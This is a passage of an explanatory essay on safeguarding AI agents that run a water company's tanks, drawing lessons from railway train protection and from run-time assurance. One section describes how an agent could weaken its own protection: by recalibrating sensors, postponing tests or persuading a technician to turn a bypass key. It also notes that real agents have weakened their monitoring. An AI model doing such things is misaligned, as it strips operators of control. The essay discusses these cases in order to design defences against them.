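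The backup must also take over when the agent stops responding. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026), a survey of language models in control systems, describes an arrangement in which the model adjusts targets every few seconds or minutes while a conventional controller handles fast changes. If a call to the model fails, the controller keeps the last setting. But if that setting was to fill the tank, the tank will overflow, much as a remembered setting led to the Yokohama collision. Each setting from the agent should therefore expire after a few minutes unless the agent renews it. Du and Chan consider the field's main open problem to be the lack of formal proofs that such combined systems stay stable.

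Engineers also have to decide when the agent gets control back. An "unlatched" system returns it as soon as the danger has passed, while a "latched" one also requires a further condition, such as a person's approval. The choice affects how often the protection has to work. Suppose the protection fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed. If the agent pushes a tank to the limit ten times a day, the protection will fail on average about once every 1,000 days, or less than three years. If a person has to investigate each time and the agent reaches the limit only once a year, it will fail on average once every 10,000 years.

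False alarms can undermine even a reliable layer. Auto GCAS, a run-time assurance system on F-16 fighter jets, pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. In May 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a turn. His instructor radioed him three times but could not fly the student's aircraft. The system's designers ranked doing no harm and not interfering above preventing collisions, and they let pilots switch it off. According to Hobbs and colleagues, one pilot thought a single false intervention would lead pilots to do so. This is a good reason for the water company's layer to wait until 40 m³ instead of acting at 400 m³, even though acting earlier would look safer.

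This balance is hard to strike when the safety check has to interpret a scene, as it does on an AI-driven train. In simulations for *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024), the AI detected so many nonexistent stop signals that, without extra checks, the train made no progress. Even with a check against the known positions of signals, the system could still miss some real stop signals. The tank's layer has a much easier task because a float switch can measure the water level without AI.

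### When stopping does harm

A train standing in a station can usually wait. A town that uses 20 m³ a minute from a tank holding 1,200 m³ will empty it in an hour if the pumps stay off. If firefighters need a reserve of 300 m³, the pumps can stay off for only 45 minutes. Low pressure can also let dirty water seep into the pipes.

The company should therefore distinguish between stopping a pump and stopping the agent. Stopping the agent hands the pumps to the backup controller, while stopping a pump starts a countdown that shows the control room when the supply will run short. Self-driving cars need similar fallbacks. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (Fu, Groote and colleagues, 2020) proposes several reduced driving modes, because a car may need several minutes to find a safe place to stop. The simplest mode uses no sensors and just stops the vehicle.

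Some situations have no obviously safe action. If a main bursts, the tank level falls and the backup starts the pumps, which sends more water into the street. On a hot day, the same fall would mean that people needed the water. A simple controller can't distinguish a burst main from high demand, so a person may have to choose which part of the town loses its supply.

This also limits how much a water company can borrow from one of the clearest railway proposals for AI. Erskine and Milburn (2019), in *Digital Train Control*, suggest that ATP should supervise every command from an AI system on a train. The AI could impose tighter limits than ATP does, or lift limits it had imposed itself, but never loosen ATP's own. On a railway, a tighter limit almost always means going slower or stopping sooner. By contrast, closing a water valve protects the tank from overflowing but may cut off a hospital's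 supply. The company would have to work out for each valve whether opening or closing it is safer, and for some valves the answer would depend on the situation.

### Hazards that nobody listed

ATP enforces a short list of limits, mainly on where a train may go and how fast. A general agent can send emails, write software and order parts, so nobody can list everything it might do wrong. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues for this reason that no single layer of enforcement is adequate. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) warns that the Simplex design is hard to apply to language-model agents because they fail through faulty reasoning rather than broken hardware.

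However, a protection layer doesn't have to recognise faulty reasoning. The float switch stops an overflow whether the agent misread a forecast, followed a forged instruction or was trying to save money. A tank and its pipes have fairly few physical hazards, even if the agent can make many kinds of mistake.

But the agent can do harm while every reading stays within its limits. For example, it could repeatedly give one district the lowest permitted pressure because pumping there costs more. Rules in software can cover some of these cases. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examined the written requirements for three kinds of specialised agent, for customer service, in-car assistance and medical records. Ordinary code could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%), mostly with simple checks such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer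 who wants to cancel it. The rest included some that call for common sense or forbid the agent to invent information.

In the study, agents broke enforceable rules in 20% to 78% of tasks when the rules appeared only in their instructions. Checks in code removed a large class of these violations without making the agents less able to finish their work. The figures may not carry over to water, and a language model wrote the medical requirements, but the study is still good evidence against relying on instructions alone.

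An agent's advice also needs checking if operators tend to follow it. *ADMITBench* (2026), a test for language models that advise industrial operators, treats each recommendation as untrusted. A separate evaluator checks whether the recommended action is eligible and, if not, records the first requirement it fails. A water company could use the same approach before letting the agent control anything, though the test is not a certified protection layer.

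### An agent that can reach its own protection

ATO drives a train but has no tools for rewriting ATP. An agent with access to the company's network, however, might be able to change an alarm setting or recalibrate a level sensor, and the backup controller would then work as designed but act on a false reading. OpenAI's agents have already weakened their own monitoring.

The company can prevent much of this by giving the protection layer its own sensor and no network connection that can carry commands to it. The layer can still send readings out. There is also a case for keeping AI out of the layer. Erskine and Milburn reported in 2019 that the general standard for safety-related electronics advised against using AI for any function above the lowest integrity level.

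An agent could still affect the layer through people. If it schedules maintenance, it might postpone the sensor's annual test. It could also give a technician a convincing but wrong reason to turn the bypass key. The control room's agreement is a useful safeguard only if the controller looks at the layer's own readings. If both the technician and the controller rely on the agent's explanation, the second approval adds little.

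### Running the system without the agent

A railway that removes its drivers also loses people who can drive its trains. Similarly, after a few years of using an AI agent, a water company might have nobody who remembers how to balance the tanks by hand, or might have removed the local controls to save money.

The backup controller gives staff time to reach the equipment and take over, so it must be able to run for as long as that takes. Suppose the company extends the agent to 20 sites and the agent fails at all of them at once. Five technicians cover four sites each, with a 30-minute drive to each site and 15 minutes of work there. They finish after 3 hours, so the backup has to keep the water flowing for at least that long.

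Staff also need practice. The Lindenwold line in Philadelphia had each operator drive one trip a day by hand, and the water company could similarly have staff run one tank manually each week. The company would lose some of the electricity savings, and staff would occasionally make a mistake, but it would happen on a day the company had chosen.

### Narrowing the task

The company could respond to the four simultaneous alarms by hiring more controllers or by limiting what the agent can do. Suppose equipment outside the agent's control cuts the net filling rate from 40 to 10 m³ a minute once a tank has room for only 400 m³. One controller then has 40 minutes instead of 10, and can deal with 13 alarms in turn instead of three. At the original rate, 13 alarms would require five controllers, who would have little to do on most days. With the cap, each tank takes half an hour longer to fill. ATP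 imposes a similar limit when it lowers a train's permitted speed near a stopping point.

Railway history also supports narrowing the range of conditions an automated system must handle. According to Erskine and Milburn, automation is much harder on open main lines than on metros, where fences and platform doors keep most surprises out. Lecture slides from the University of Warwick similarly say that full automation became feasible as railways were gradually closed off from their surroundings. Lille's metro could run without drivers from its opening in 1983 partly because barriers kept people off the track.

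The argument applies to software as well. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) note in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* that a system with a smaller range of functions may be able to perform them with less human help. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 agent safety tests. None of the 55 for general-purpose agents set out checkable rules for the agent's behaviour across tasks, but five of the 25 for specialised agents did.

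A narrow task is also easier to test. If the agent can choose only one of five demand levels for each of four districts, it has 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 possible forecasts, and engineers could simulate all of them under a range of conditions. With 13 districts there would be more than 1.2 billion, so even a few choices per district can produce too many forecasts to check completely.

Using narrow agents has drawbacks. A general agent might be most useful on an evening when a main bursts, the power fails and firefighters need water, because it could combine information that no specialised program was built to use. With a narrow agent, staff would have to handle that emergency themselves and, as Bainbridge warned, they would have had little practice. Several narrow agents can also conflict, for example when one is filling a tank while another is reducing pressure in the same pipe. And the company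 can't close off its network as Lille closed off its track, since pipes burst and anyone with the right tool can open a hydrant.

A company can avoid some of these drawbacks by limiting the agent's actions more tightly than its information. In the simulations by Wen and colleagues, forecasting six hours ahead instead of two cut energy use from 2.03 to 0.85 megawatt-hours per hour and reduced breaches of both pressure limits, even though the language model had no direct control of the pumps. A false event listing can mislead an agent that reads widely, but if the agent can only choose a demand level, the protection layer can contain the resulting poor forecast. Limiting the agent this way wouldn't help much with the burst main, where somebody has to be able to take over the pumps.
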